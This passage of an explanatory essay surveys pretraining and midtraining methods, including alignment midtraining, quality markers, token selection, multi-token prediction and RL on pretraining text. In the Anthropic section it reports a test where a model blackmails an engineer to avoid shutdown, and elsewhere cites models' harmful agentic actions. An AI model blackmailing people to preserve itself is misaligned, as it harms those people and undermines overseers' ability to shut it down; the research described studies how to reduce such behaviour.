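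The tests were still very close to the documents, since both describe an AI facing a choice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a harder trial. The researchers trained two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, one with examples of AIs behaving well and the other with examples of AIs behaving badly. Both versions then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The version trained on good examples still made better choices in the multiple-choice scenarios, but only slightly. On most of the seven chat tests, there was little difference between the two. Both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. On tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

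This fits poorly with the idea that a model becomes the character described in its training data. OpenAI hypothesizes that documents about misbehaviour, whether they show good or bad conduct, make the issue more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour from RL more efficiently.

Anthropic has had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In a fictional test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through RL, and Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

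The two companies' documents differed, but so did their RL. Anthropic's RL in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Documents may help most when later training pushes in the same direction.

### What documents can and can't settle

Documents can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

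The same method worked on more serious behaviour. Training on documents that explained a set of principles, then fine-tuning on conversations that applied them, cut one model's rate of harmful actions as an agent from 68% to 5% and another's from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with enough of that fine-tuning data, the second model did about as well without the documents.

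In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such an effect can break easily. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter, even when that costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

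The result is less surprising if we treat the examples as evidence about motives. Suppose the documents favour the charter by a million to one, and each conflicting example is twice as likely to come from a profit-seeker as from a charter-follower. Twenty conflicting examples would cancel those odds. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so they don't shift the odds back towards the charter.

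Researchers disagree about when to add this kind of material. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes models trained with short first-person comments, written to reflect a constitution, in about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models trained on them only at the end. The advantage in dilemmas was about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much data. Adding the comments only at the end was enough to help models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. These models had only SFT afterwards, so it is unknown whether the advantage of adding comments early would last through extensive RL.

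### Marking good and bad text

A developer who deletes bad text also loses anything else a model could learn from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the text and put a marker before each sentence or line of code showing whether an automatic scorer rated it good or bad. The model learned to predict both kinds, and after training the researchers had it generate text following the "good" marker. The marker works like the technical term that made an expert author more likely, except that the developer adds it deliberately.

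The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Marking the pretraining text reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and was much more effective than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on marked text. Marking also gave the best overall trade-off between behaviour and ability of the five methods tested, which included deleting bad text and penalising the model for predicting it.

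Another method multiplied each segment's loss by e^(R/β), where R is the segment's score. An ideal predictor trained this way would match the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, if the RL started from a perfect predictor of the text. In principle, a developer could therefore get the same model by building the reward into pretraining, but simple markers worked better in these experiments.

All of these methods depend on the scorer. In the Australian example, where 70% of writers say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, suppose that a scorer marks 90% of the correct sentences as good and 10% of the wrong ones. After the "good" marker, an ideal predictor says Canberra with a probability of

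(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

If the scorer gives both answers the same score, the figure stays at 70%. If it gives confident prose higher scores and the people who say Sydney write more confidently, the figure falls below 70%. Korbak and colleagues evaluated the finished models with the same scorers they had used on the training text, so their results couldn't reveal a scorer's mistakes.

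Later work used markers mainly to speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text, then omitting the addresses near the end of training so the model can work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), finer-grained quality scores do help. A crude label may therefore be enough to steer a model's output but contain too little information to help it learn faster.

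Developers can also choose which tokens to train on. Rho-1, a 2024 project, used a reference model trained on high-quality text and computed for each token

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

It then trained only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. If the model has a loss of 4.6 on "Canberra" and the reference model has 0.4, the excess is 4.2 and the token stays in. If both have a loss of 2.3 on a random digit in a serial number, the excess is zero and the token is left out. This addresses the complaint that the ordinary loss weights every token equally, but the selection now depends on which tokens the reference model predicts well.

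*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) proposes using a post-trained model as a more powerful judge. This model rewrites passages of pretraining text for a new model and judges continuations for quality, safety and factuality. If it has learned a popular misconception, though, it could leave the mistake in the text or even add it.

### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, a model predicts the next k tokens from the same context, usually with an extra output layer for each additional position. The loss at position t becomes

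−Σⱼ ln pⱼ(wₜ₊ⱼ | w₁, …, wₜ), for j = 1, …, k

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The other terms train the model to predict later tokens without seeing the ones in between, which should make it harder to learn the shortcut that made models fail on the path-finding task. According to *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study by Gloeckle and colleagues found that this method helped models learn more from the same data and generate text faster, with larger gains in bigger models.

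Small models may not benefit from multi-token prediction. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on a Korean language model, compared it with ordinary next-token prediction under identical conditions at about a billion parameters, and next-token prediction had the higher average score. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) gives a possible reason. Part of the training signal for a later token usefully pulls the early prediction towards the one the model will make when it reaches that position, but the rest is noise that interferes with learning. Removing the noise, by using the model's own next-token predictions as targets for the extra ones, improved next-token perplexity and accuracy over standard multi-token prediction in every model tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

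Multi-token prediction changes how far ahead a model predicts during training, but it still rewards the model for matching the text, including any mistakes the writer made.

### Rewarding thoughts that improve the prediction

A more radical idea is to use RL on ordinary text, so that the model learns to reason before it predicts. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a written thought by how much it raises the probability of the actual next token:

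r = ln p(token | context, thought) − ln p̄(token | context)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. Take a page that contains "347 × 28 = 9,716", and treat the answer as one token:

1. The model reads the text up to the equals sign and writes several thoughts. One multiplies correctly, and another makes a mistake.
2. The copy, which has no thought to help it, gives 9,716 a probability of 2%.
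3. After the correct thought, the model gives 9,716 a probability of 90%. The reward is ln(0.90/0.02), or 3.8.
4. After the mistaken thought, it gives 9,716 only 1%. The reward is ln(0.01/0.02), or −0.7.
5. Training makes thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

No person has to write or check an answer, and the reward favours real calculation. But suppose a page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the copy gives "Sydney" 30%. If the model recalls the right answer in its thought and this lowers the probability of "Sydney" to 1%, the reward is −3.4. If it instead notes that the writer is careless and this raises the probability to 60%, the reward is 0.7. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss. If 70% of writers say Canberra and the copy already predicts this perfectly, a thought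 that makes the model 99% sure of Canberra has an expected reward of −0.78, the negative of the KL divergence in the first Australian example.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward, which is 1 if the model's guess matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. A model gets the most reward by guessing what most writers would write, so here it would learn to answer Canberra, but it would also learn the mistake on questions that most writers get wrong.

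"Reinforcement Pre-Training" started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, and trained it on competition mathematics, using only tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. This filter is rougher than Rho-1's because it could also keep random digits. Accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%, and the model's score on a set of reasoning questions rose from 51.2 to 56.3. Ordinary next-token training on the same text cut that score to 10.7, but this is a weak comparison because the training probably disrupted the model's habit of reasoning before answering.

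Hatamizadeh and colleagues have better controls, and they started from base models. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method with 170 million tokens beat ordinary training with the same computation and 35 times as much text, by 43.4 to 38.0. In a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, the average score rose far above that of a version that simply continued to 20 trillion:

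| 12-billion-parameter model | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prediction | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Rewarded thoughts | 61.3 | 68.1 |

In this model, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training, although the paper describes the gains as compounding with it. On science questions, with scores averaged over four sampled answers, the ordinary model finished ahead, 66.9 to 64.8. Post-training would apparently have produced much of the early advantage anyway.

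Several successors still judge predictions against the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards the model for predicting a whole segment instead of one token, and *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts the approach to looped language models, which reuse the same layers several times. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes these methods as an effective warm-up for later RL, which seems about right on the current evidence.

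### Why next-token prediction is still the basis

Leading developers disclosed little about their pretraining objectives in 2026, but what they published suggests that they are adding to next-token prediction rather than replacing it. OpenAI reported next-token losses for its base models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's constitution documents change the training data but not the objective. Teoh describes multi-token prediction as common in pretraining, and *AdaMTP* (2026) also reports its use in large industrial models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) places RL after SFT, as the last stage of training.

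The most obvious reason is compute. Ordinary pretraining corrects the model on every token of a text in a single pass. In the main experiments of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens, to learn from one token of text. They applied the reward to only one token per document. Shorter thoughts take less compute, but limiting them to 64 tokens reduced the average score from 42 to 11.5.

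RL on text also needs a good predictor to start from. A network with random parameters would write gibberish instead of reasoning, and it would learn very little from the rewards. So even if developers use RL on reasoning for more of the later stages of training, something like next-token prediction probably has to come first.

Changing the data is much cheaper, and developers can do it without giving up breadth. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports no obvious loss of ability from introducing rephrased text and examples of refusals earlier in a 600-billion-token run. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, so they did only one run per condition. No developer has published a comparison at the largest scale. That would require pretraining two far larger models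 that differed only in the added documents, then putting both through the developer's full RL.
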